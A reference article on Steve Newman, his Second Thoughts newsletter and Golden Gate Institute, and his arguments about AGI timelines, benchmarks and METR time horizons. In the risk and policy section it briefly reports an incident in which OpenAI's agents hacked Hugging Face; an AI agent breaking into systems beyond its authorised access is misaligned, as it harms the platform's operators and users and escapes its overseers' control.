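# Steve Newman on how near AGI is and how fast AI progresses

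## Who Steve Newman is, what he writes and what he means by AGI

Steve Newman is a software engineer and company founder in California who writes *Second Thoughts*, a newsletter about where artificial intelligence is heading and how fast. He says his biggest claim to fame is Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs. He expects AI to change nearly everything, but he has kept doubting that it will do so as soon as the boldest forecasters think.

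### Career

Newman learned to program in 1975, on a Teletype terminal that saved programs to paper tape, and by 1985 he was doing it for a living. He and his two co-founders created Writely because they were fed up with emailing Word files back and forth. At Google, he was technical lead on the company's first transactional database to span several regions, and he led the effort to unify file management across Google's office applications. In 2011 he started Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne bought in 2021 and whose software now powers SentinelOne's data platform. He left in early 2023, according to *About This Blog*. In *Steve Newman*, a fellowship profile from the Roots of Progress Institute, he recalls falling "down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced its model GPT-4, in March 2023.

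This record is most relevant to software, which Newman has watched people build for four decades. Forecasts of very fast AI progress usually begin with the automation of programming. He claims no inside knowledge of how the leading models are trained. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he guessed that about a thousand people could explain what really goes into making the models better, and said he had no feel for it himself. He also said that he no longer runs a software company, so he knows how professional teams now work from what they tell him. He was using AI coding tools himself to build about fifteen personal projects on evenings and weekends.

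### The newsletter and the institute

The newsletter began as "Am I Stronger Yet?", a title Newman had used for a blog from 2010 to 2012. The title plays on the saying that whatever does not kill you makes you stronger. Newman joked that nearly half a century of writing bugs had given him plenty of chances to get stronger. He wanted to ask how capable AI systems were, where they were going, how worried or excited people should be, and what anyone could do about it. He had earlier tried something similar with climate change in a newsletter called *Climateer*.

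In April 2025 he changed the name and announced a nonprofit to go with it. The founding essay, Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, starts with two conflicting forecasts. A group of forecasters had just published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in as little as three years. At about the same time, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with two researchers from Epoch AI under the title "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the board. The disagreement was therefore larger than the difference between three and 30 years, because the shorter forecast was for the more demanding milestone. Newman regarded both groups as highly qualified, but although he spent a large part of every day following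 the subject, he could not see how their views related to each other.

Newman thought the experts were talking past one another, and he proposed bringing them together to talk. He admitted that this sounds too obvious to be a plan, but argued that this was exactly why nobody was doing it. The Golden Gate Institute for AI therefore convenes people from different fields and publishes explanations for a general audience. Its four subjects are how fast AI will advance, economic effects, democracy and governance, and how to realise the benefits. Newman is chairman and president. Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a social-impact venture fund and an AI consulting practice for nonprofits, is chief executive, and Rachel Weinberg became director of events. The newsletter's new title reflects Newman's view that announcements and quick reactions are first thoughts. He prefers to write later and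 work out why the reactions conflict.

### The Curve

The institute's best-known activity is The Curve, a conference on the large questions about AI that predates the institute. Weinberg founded it and ran the first meeting, which drew 220 people in November 2024. Newman credits her in his founding essay, though others sometimes credit him, as in the title of his *Cognitive Revolution* interview. The second meeting took place on October 3–5, 2025, at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) announced it for 250 people, and about 350 came. The third took place on October 2–4, 2026. In April 2026, Newman hoped to hold two in 2027.

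The organisers design the weekend around conversation and encourage people to skip sessions to talk. Some talks run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In *bending the curve*, Mowshowitz described the 2025 meeting as a place where people who want faster AI and people who fear it mostly get along.

Newman has left most of the writing about the conference to guests. Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, from 2025, collects short pieces by attendees. Its introduction draws only two lessons, that people came away with valuable insights and relationships and that nobody could have predicted which ones. The fullest accounts are by the writer Eli Pariser. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser reported a general sense in 2025 that AI systems able to build their own successors were perhaps a few years away and perhaps much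 longer. A year later the mood was darker. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) found that most people he spoke with accepted a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda at the laboratories by the end of 2027. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, put a limited form of superintelligence perhaps five to ten years away, which was one of the longer estimates. Newman told the audience that no single person could make sense of developments any longer. Afterwards he wrote that he felt "sobered" by the work still to do but "heartened" by people's readiness to do it.

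A shift like that at the conference is decent evidence of how opinion moves among people who already take AI seriously, but it does little to show that they are right. Pariser says himself that he saw only a small part of the event, and the guest list is not a sample of expert opinion. According to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the invited participants share the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology. That excludes people who think AI will fizzle, but not those who expect slow change. Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researcher who argues that AI will spread like earlier technologies, held a session there in 2025 with AI 2027's lead author on what the two of them agree about.

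### The questions beneath the policy disputes

A few months before he announced the institute, Newman explained the theory behind it in *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, published in Second Thoughts. He argued that disputes over AI policy seem to be about values but often rest on unstated assumptions about facts. The first of the five questions he listed was how large AI's impact will be and when it will come.

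He illustrates this with two forecasts from 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar panels that captures the sun's entire output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in the United States. People who believe one forecast will find the policies of those who believe the other senseless, even if they all agree about what is good.

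The second question is whether a catastrophe could arrive without warning. If it could, governments have to act before there is evidence of harm, but they can wait if smaller failures would come first. The third is whether rival countries can cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027, thought they could not, because a three-month lead might be decisive and each side would be tempted to break any agreement. Newman's fourth question is whether the world is safer with one dominant power or several, which depends largely on whether new technology favours attack or defence. The last is whether AI systems might deserve rights. He concedes that this question may never be settled as a matter of fact, even in hindsight.

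The diagnosis holds up well for timing and less well for later items on the list. Newman wrote that opponents of regulation generally think AI will not be that big a deal. But Aschenbrenner thought it would be enormous and soon, and concluded that America and its allies should race. A short timeline makes the matter urgent but doesn't determine what to do. After the 2025 conference, Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, similarly observed that optimists and pessimists often start from the same facts but differ in their sense of pace, control and trust. Pace is Newman's first question, but trust is a separate issue, since two people could agree on the year AGI arrives and still disagree about whether any company should own it. Newman does acknowledge that some disputes are about values, and that some people reason backwards from the regulation they want.

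### Risk and policy

Newman declines to take a side on whether AI will be good or bad. In the founding essay, he lists better health care, a faster-growing economy and a full-time tutor for every child among the possible benefits, and warns that needless restrictions could cripple them. The possible harms he lists include disrupted labour markets, a wave of bioterrorism and surveillance states beyond anything Orwell imagined. His greatest fear in the essay is that decision-makers cannot find their way while the experts contradict each other. He says this confusion had kept governments from adopting even basic transparency measures, which would have helped everyone decide what to do next.

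That is a modest demand, and it suits someone who thinks the facts are in dispute, because transparency produces facts. Newman's proposals are rarely more specific than this. When the newsletter published Leicht's guest essay on political cooperation, *A Coalition For The Future*, an editor's note added that the institute does not endorse specific policy proposals. The people around him have become bolder. At the 2026 conference, several speakers suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become, according to Newsroom America's *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), which summarised a report by the technology newsletter Platformer. Platformer traced the new urgency partly to the laboratories' own accounts of their progress towards self-improving AI, and partly to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his note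 on the conference, Newman mentions risks and challenges but does not name any measures.

He has also acknowledged that some harms he expected did not appear. In April 2026 he was puzzled that AI had not produced more fraud, and that so few people had been harmed by giving AI agents access to their email and files. He suggested that criminals may be as slow to adopt new tools as everyone else. He also recalled the Tylenol poisonings of the early 1980s, noting that anyone could have tampered with products on a shop shelf long before then, but hardly anyone did. He did not find this fully convincing, because cybersecurity has many counterexamples, and he left the question open.

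### What he means by AGI

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman counted a system as AGI if it could "cost-effectively" take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people. The 95% also covers jobs that do not exist yet. He chose an economic threshold, rather than one based on whether the machine thinks as a person does, because he cares about consequences. He thought "seriously world-changing impacts", good and bad, might start to appear somewhere around that level.

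Each part of the wording makes the definition harder to meet. "Cost-effectively" rules out a system that can do an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary. The clause about later jobs makes the requirement grow over time, because people whom AI displaces will move into whatever work it does worst. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, whose definition is close to Newman's, make the same observation. Because an economy includes work such as plumbing and nursing, 95% of it, read literally, seems to require capable robots, and Newman has been especially unsure about robotics. Aschenbrenner meant something narrower, a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company and does what a new hire does at a computer. He could therefore name a much earlier year than Newman even if they agreed about what any particular machine can do.

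The definition is about what AI *can* do, so AGI could arrive even if adoption is slow. Newman wrote that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests might keep AI out of much of the economy, but that this would not show AGI was far off unless they also held up the development of AI itself. This is sensible, but it makes the threshold hard to observe, because nobody can tell from employment statistics whether AI has reached the 95% figure if employers have not yet tried using it.

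By April 2026 he was calling the term AGI "useless". He still thought a system with "all the smart at all the things" was some distance away, citing Jeff Dean, the Google engineer, and Terence Tao, the mathematician, as examples of such ability. This standard is in one respect higher than the economic test he used in 2025, because most paid work does not require a Dean or a Tao. AI could in principle pass the economic test and still fall short of them. His later remarks about how far off such a system is therefore do not directly indicate when he expects AI to pass the 2025 test.

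His arguments also use some technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal more or less independently over an extended period. A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Newman's main objection to the evidence for fast progress starts from the fact that benchmarks and time horizons both favour tasks that someone can mark right or wrong.

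## What he thinks AI still lacks, and why benchmarks hide it

That objection is persuasive only if tasks that are hard to grade require something AI lacks. Newman thinks they do, but he has trouble saying what it is. "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why," he wrote in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a list of loosely connected ideas from August 2025. He suggested memory and continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight, but called all of them debatable.

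He had been more definite in 2023, when he commented on the forum LessWrong, as snewman, that language models lacked long-term memory and the ability to do exploratory work, meaning the planning, drafts and revisions that come before a finished product. By April 2024 he had added robust reasoning and creative insight to the list. Sixteen months later, in Second Thoughts' *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*, he wrote that reasoning models had arguably dealt with exploration and robust reasoning. He saw no fundamental advance in memory, although the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had grown from 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) in GPT-4 Turbo to 400,000 in GPT-5. Yet agents that could pursue long-term goals in the real world seemed to him further off than before.

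Newman cited several odd failures as evidence. Anthropic let its Claude 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for a month. Claude told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and sold some goods at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In AI Village, a public experiment in which several models pursue goals side by side, GPT-5 spent a week playing Minesweeper without coming close to a win, interrupted mainly by its trouble sharing a spreadsheet. Newman noticed that when he speculated about GPT-5 in 2024, he had not thought to ask whether it could set priorities; earlier models had been too weak for that to matter.

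He compares this to the film shows at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference he used to attend. Each year's images looked real to him until the next year's showed what had been missing. The comparison fairly describes how people have judged AI, but it makes his position hard to refute, because a new gap can always replace one that closes. It also gives no way to tell how many gaps remain or how quickly developers will close them, both of which are needed for a forecast.

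### Learning from few examples

Newman's most developed candidate is sample-efficient learning, the ability to pick up an idea or skill from a few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to highways and snow. Newman suspects that evolution optimised people for this kind of learning. The human genome holds a few billion bits, and he guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of tested decisions, far more than engineers put into a language model. Developers make up for crude designs with vast amounts of data and computing power.

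One reader answered that a human takes about fifteen years to learn to drive, counting from birth, because a teenager starts with long practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. This is a good objection to the number but a weaker one to the general point, because fifteen years is still a small fraction of the driving that Waymo needed.

Waymo has since shown that a system that needs a lot of practice can still learn to drive well. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans" (Fortune, November 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That same month, Waymo paused freeway rides across the United States after several cars drove into a construction closure. Newman defines AGI economically, so what matters is whether the finished system does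 the job at a reasonable price, and poor sample efficiency does not prevent that where data is plentiful. Poor sample efficiency matters more in the many jobs that nobody can practise for millions of hours.

Newman doubted that language models learn efficiently inside the context window, as some people believe because models can pick up a new idea from a few examples in a question. He suggested that the examples might only help the model retrieve ideas it had already learned in training. If models did learn efficiently in context, he thought, they should do well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from two or three pairs of images. He conceded in a footnote that some models scored well on the first version of the test, and that unfamiliarity with pixelated images might explain part of their trouble with later versions.

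Readers disputed this, arguing that models were weaker than people only in degree and were improving, and that he had not shown any large qualitative barrier. He agreed that he had not supported the claim and called the post "a vibes piece". He still had the intuition that some of the progress, such as that on continuous learning, was like climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon.

### Learning on the job

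Continuous learning means taking in new skills and knowledge while doing a task. People do it all the time, but a language model's network stays fixed after release. Newman compares this to doing all of one's work in the first hour on the job. A new employee is also lost on the first day, but gets better. Newman thinks models often disappoint when companies try to build them deeply into their work because they can't learn this way.

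Newman doubts that the context window, the usual answer to this problem, can provide enough memory for large projects. The window holds the instructions, the conversation and the model's own reasoning so far. In the standard design, the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows much faster than the text. Newman also saw nothing in the models of 2025 comparable to the control people have over their memories. People recall memories when they need them, let others lie dormant and merge many experiences into a general lesson.

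He was also sceptical of a popular plan to apprentice AIs to every job and then merge what they learn into one model. A model trained as an accountant and one trained as a therapist would have changed in different ways, and combining them might ruin both. The accounting model would also have learned clients' secrets, which someone would have to remove.

Deployed models in late 2026 still do not learn in the full sense he meant, but the substitutes have improved. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from 2026, describes models that keep written notes between sessions and summarise their own work when the context window fills up, so that they can carry on. Newer models are better at judging which notes are relevant, a crude version of the selective memory Newman found missing. In the essay's example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always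 brings it up. *The one gap everyone agrees on*, a blog post by the software vendor ClawSouls, mentions an OpenAI feature called Dreaming that consolidates memories between sessions. It also reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told investors that continuous learning is what today's models lack.

In 2023, Newman and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, disagreed about whether AI needs real long-term memory. Newman called note-keeping and similar workarounds rigid and old-fashioned, and did not think a model could complete a week-long software project without such memory. Kokotajlo thought the workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering. The evidence now favours Kokotajlo, at least for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives time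 horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, about two-thirds of a working week.

### Why large projects might be different

A week is still short for a professional software project, and Newman's argument about long tasks is mostly about longer ones. He argues that a large project can't be neatly divided among separate agents, because working on each piece teaches things that matter for the rest. When he finishes one piece of a program, he also understands the problem a little better, knows more of the existing code and may have found a handy way of testing it. Twenty such small lessons can eventually lead him to rethink the whole design. If an agent writes the code for one piece and then loses its memory, the rest of the project can't benefit from what it learned.

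In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from late 2025, Newman illustrates this with his companies Writely and Scalyr. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year of work. They fixed problems as they arose, put off whatever they could, and kept the whole system in their heads. Scalyr took roughly 100 person-years over a decade. Its engineers had to look at a month of faults across thousands of servers and find one change that would remove a whole category of them. Midway through, its largest customer left, and after months of discussion the team rebuilt the business around processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply. Newman says he could not have done this in 2005. He attributes the difference to managing context, skills people develop on a particular project, and metacognition (noticing where the team gets stuck and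 changing how it works).

The example is persuasive about people, but AI may not have to run a large project as Scalyr's engineers did, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write down far more of what they learn than a human team would. Newman himself notes that evolution may not have optimised people for month-long projects either, in which case AI might far surpass them, as it did in chess. A reader who works in language-model research objected that the average project in that field takes three or four months, and even major ones rarely exceed nine, so AI could automate much of the research long before it could build another Scalyr.

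Newman also worries about how models are trained. Developers have a model attempt a practice task, then adjust its network according to whether it succeeded. Success or failure carries about one bit of information, which is tolerable if an attempt takes minutes but would mean about one bit a month for month-long projects. He had similarly argued in 2023 that the internet has enormous amounts of finished text but few records of people thinking their way through a week of work.

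The part of this argument about elapsed time is weaker. An AI may need only hours for a task that takes a person a month, and developers can run thousands of attempts at once and score intermediate steps. But they still pay for every attempt, so learning more from each one becomes more valuable as tasks get longer.

### METR's trend

The best-known evidence against Newman's caution is METR's chart of time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks to estimate each model's horizon. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years. When Newman wrote about the chart in August 2025, GPT-5 had just reached a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

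He was puzzled that the line was so steady. A robot that can assemble ten bookshelves can assemble 20, so he wondered why a 20-minute project should be harder for an AI than a ten-minute one. His explanation is that every project mixes skills, from writing a single line of code to designing a system's architecture. Longer projects need more of the difficult skills, but the mix varies from project to project, which smooths the line.

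Newman saw no reason for later doublings in task length to be easier than earlier ones, though he did not expect them to be harder either. Some forecasters expected them to get easier, arguing that an AI that can plan and correct itself for a month has nearly everything it needs for two. Newman disagreed because, given two months, he might spend the first weeks building prototypes or learning a new programming technique, which would make no sense in a one-month project. In a footnote, he added that the doubling time might recently have fallen to four months, but that the data could not settle it.

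The footnote has turned out to be more accurate. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was four hours and 50 minutes by the start of 2026, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues now find a doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-5's result, a seven-month doubling would have led to about ten hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling to a little over 30. The actual figure is 27 hours, though METR has added harder tasks, so this result and GPT-5's don't come from the same test.

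METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

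Developers have also been increasing their efforts, so faster doublings do not prove that Newman was wrong about difficulty. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis from early 2026, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow as quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

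The new pace makes some of his estimates out of date. Newman reasoned that AI will not have fully automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. Starting from two-hour tasks, he counted about 16 doublings, which would take until early 2035 at seven months each or the early 2030s at four. Starting from 27-hour tasks, about 13 doublings remain, which would take until the second half of 2030 at 3.6 months each. He would add time for reliability, since models still fail half the time on tasks of the lengths measured.

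He also judged OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "unambiguously inconsistent" with the trend. On the seven-month trend, horizons would have reached about 49 hours by then, a little more than a working week. On the current trend, they would reach about three and a half months, roughly the length of the research projects his reader described. OpenAI may still miss the goal, but the goal is no longer inconsistent with the trend.

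### What benchmarks leave out

All these projections depend on METR's tasks resembling real work, and Newman's doubts about that assumption have held up best. A benchmark problem comes with everything the solver needs, whereas an employee has to ask colleagues, search a company's files and guess what a vague request means. Newman calls such benchmark problems "encapsulated". The human times in METR's original study have a similar weakness, because the people it timed did not know the code they were working on. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same tasks. A 50-minute horizon might therefore correspond to only three to ten minutes of an experienced employee's time. A reader replied that this handicap should shrink on longer tasks, because anyone who spends months on a project learns its context, and Newman largely agreed.

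Newman thinks people pay too little attention to the outputs, which a benchmark marks only as right or wrong. Code can produce the desired result and still be needlessly long, duplicate other code or complicate later work. Over the years, an AI might turn a codebase into a bloated mess or, because it never tires, keep it in better order than people do. Newman did not claim to know which. METR has tested part of this. According to an emptysqua.re review of its research, METR found in a follow-up on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, that about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

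The third problem is selection. Benchmark designers measure what is easy to measure, and developers can most easily train models on the same kind of task, because reinforcement learning needs a score. Benchmark scores therefore rise fastest where training works best, and are a weaker guide to how well AI does other tasks. If Newman is right, performance should depend on how easy the answer is to check as well as on how long the task is.

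Researchers now report something close to this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of the year on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This weakens Newman's claim that length itself is a barrier, but supports his claim that checkable tasks are a special case. METR's update included some tasks that are hard to score, and models are improving on those too. But when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had warned in January that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months requires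 collaboration. METR wrote that it was unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a person's job independently.

The largest estimate of the gap comes from the writer Ramez Naam (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The comparison is rough, since he had to infer the expected horizons from a composite index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

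Even if the figure is right, its importance depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would trail the benchmarks by only a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is widening, though his trend covers only a few months of company data. A widening gap would be a much more serious problem for forecasts that AGI is near. Newman raised this possibility in 2025, noting that wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than solar panels and that AI might likewise improve at different rates in different kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best tests it could find were still simulated vending machines, AI Village, and a real shop and café managed by AI.

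### Insight and mathematics

In mathematics, where answers are the most clear-cut, Newman's doubt is about how AI reaches them. In 2025, models were doing well on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, but he thought they mostly solved them "the wrong way", by recalling an obscure theorem that made the problem easy or by grinding out a long answer through brute force. He described this as superhuman crystallised knowledge (what one has already learned) compensating for weak fluid intelligence (working out something new). He had learned from his own youth not to read too much into such results. In high school he won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had been programming for nearly ten years, but he says he would still have been of little use to an engineering team.

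Newman had called the FrontierMath results arguably superhuman, but admitted when challenged that this was too glib. He had based the claim on a contest in which OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average human team but not the teams' combined score. He also accepted that models sometimes solve the problems properly.

Newman wrote that even if AI began to settle open problems, mathematicians might still have to do the real work of advancing the field, because much of a proof's value lies in what people learn while finding it. He suspected that getting from solutions to solutions with insight would not be a short step, though he allowed that this "could be cope". Sceptics had a case for a while. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), a 2026 essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they had looked.

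In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

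The models could not have found a new proof by recall alone, although they may have combined known techniques at great length. The computer check guarantees that the proof is correct, but cannot show whether it contains an idea people will learn from. Mathematicians will find that out by trying the method on other problems. If it works there, Newman's distinction will be much weaker in mathematics.

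He also asked whether a model with judgement and insight in mathematics or coding would have a head start in messier fields. A month after the proof, METR failed to get a single useful evaluation design from the models it tested, which suggests that any head start is still small. The comparison is loose because METR was testing public models, and laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

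## His slow and fast paths to AGI, and how his estimates moved

The two futures that Newman described in January 2025 also differ mainly in whether skill at checkable problems carries over to messier work. In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) set out the slowest path to AGI he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face", then listed signs for telling them apart. He also posted the essay on LessWrong, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He was writing just after the reasoning models o1 and o3 had revived hopes for AI, following a run of articles claiming that it had hit a wall.

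### The slow path

On the slow path, those articles are right about training bigger models on more data, the method that drove progress from 2018 to 2023. Good new data is hard to find, and the cost of larger models is hard to justify. Reasoning models keep improving, but only at encapsulated tasks. Problems that take a person more than a few hours are especially hard, because they require access to information out in the world and a sense of which approach to try.

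Agents also disappoint. Pundits call 2025 the Year of the Agent and are still proclaiming a Year of the Agent well after 2030, much as they repeatedly proclaimed the Year of the LAN (local area network) from the 1980s into the early 1990s. Better agents require breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and such breakthroughs come only every few years.

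People still get a lot of use out of AI by handing it self-contained pieces of their jobs. Newman thought Amdahl's Law would limit the gain, because speeding up part of a job doesn't speed up the rest. If AI makes someone ten times faster at half of their work, they become about 1.8 times as productive overall. If it makes them 1,000 times faster at that half, they are still just under twice as productive. He expected AI to double the speed of the search for new ideas inside the AI companies. In 2035, where his projection stops, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but "the overall order of things is not drastically altered".

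Newman called this a lower bound on progress, barring catastrophes or deliberate pauses. Part of it has already proved wrong, at least for software, since METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours are hard to reconcile with a barrier at a few hours.

### The fast path

On the fast path, developers no longer need ever-larger models, and they have machines generate the training data. Early attempts suffered from "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse, but Newman took o1 and o3 as evidence that developers had solved the problem. AI also makes the engineers who build the training systems more productive, so the gains compound. Eventually computing power can substitute for human data and talent. Because this computing power is spread across many separate experiments rather than one enormous training run, companies can put data centres wherever they find electricity.

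Newman's fast path includes an awkward middle period in which AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding problems but still can't set a research agenda. Researchers make up for this by running so many experiments that they stumble on discoveries. Newman expected this path to need at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models. One would probably let AI keep and revise its own notes. Another would let it learn on the job, for example by getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. AI would also have to cope with messy problems that nobody can separate from their surroundings. He had "no clear idea" how developers might achieve this quickly, and assumed it only because the fast path requires it.

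Even so, he had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and he expected o3 in January 2025, about 22 months later. He counted one major breakthrough in that time, training models by reinforcement learning on machine-generated chains of reasoning. AGI needed at least several more, so he reasoned that it should take at least twice that long. Counted from January 2025, that gives September 2028, or the start of 2029 using his rounder figure of two years. Bigger budgets and help from AI might speed up progress, but developers had already used up the easy supplies of data, chips and talent, and their systems were becoming more complex.

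He could see AGI arriving sooner only if more or less all of three things happened:

- Several unexpected breakthroughs arrive within about two years, preferably on continuous learning, messy tasks and long-term planning.
- Small improvements in training cross thresholds and produce large gains in ability.
- Algorithms become efficient so quickly that companies can deploy advanced AI on a massive scale, although chip production grows slowly.

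The argument is more useful as a rough minimum than as a forecast, because its pace is based on a single interval and counting breakthroughs differently would give a different year.

### Reasoning models and the pause in scaling

Newman believed that o1 and o3 were mostly no better than earlier models at questions without black-and-white answers. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how he could know that, since performance on such questions is by definition hard to measure. Newman admitted that he was relying partly on "vibes", such as many people saying that o1 wrote no better than the older GPT-4o. He also cited OpenAI's description of o1 as mainly an advance in mathematics, science and coding, and a vague memory of benchmarks on which o1 did not beat GPT-4o. As a counterexample, he noted that o1-pro's answer to a question about Beethoven's music and the development of the piano had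 impressed the writer Dean Ball.

He also wasn't convinced that the models were reliable on technical work. An acquaintance had asked o1 and Google's Gemini for a program to download random files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and label whether they were licensed. Both "failed miserably". Newman mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, only as another example of the trend. All this is weak evidence, as he more or less said himself, which is why he wanted signs to watch for.

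His view of scaling changed more. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of OpenAI's models was at least ten times larger than the one before. GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters (the connections in its network) by the best public estimate, and in August 2025 Newman was not sure that anyone had deployed a larger model since. In the slow path, models stop growing because data is short and larger models cost more. In Second Thoughts, he suggested another possible reason, that companies lacked the computing capacity to serve a larger model. They already couldn't meet demand, and a smarter model would attract more users and cost more to run. If capacity was the limit, companies might not go much larger until they had built enough data centres, and the small size of their models would be weak evidence about whether larger ones would be more intelligent.

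Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This resembles Newman's fast path, in which efficiency matters more than size and computing power goes into experiments. Kaplan's account doesn't settle why models stopped growing, since a company can spend the same number of operations on a large model or on a small one trained for longer.

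### The signs, two years on

Newman thought the most important sign would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could see this, so he listed signs the public could watch. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not near. The scores in this table are this reference's own, not Newman's.

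| Sign | What Newman wanted to see | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Another major step after o3, with gains beyond mathematics and coding | Met in mathematics and coding, partly met elsewhere |
| Work outside the chat window | AI finds what it needs in a company's own files | Partly met |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Partly met |
| Agents | Widespread use, with coherent plans over several hours | Mostly met |
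| Long tasks | Users find the wait and the cost worthwhile | Met in software |
| Beyond early adopters | AI adapts to a job as a new hire would | Not met |
| Larger models | A broad advance from greater size, preferably by the end of 2025 | Unclear |
| Data-centre spending | Continued geometric growth | Met |
| Breakthroughs | At least one new technique a year on the scale of o1 | Unclear |

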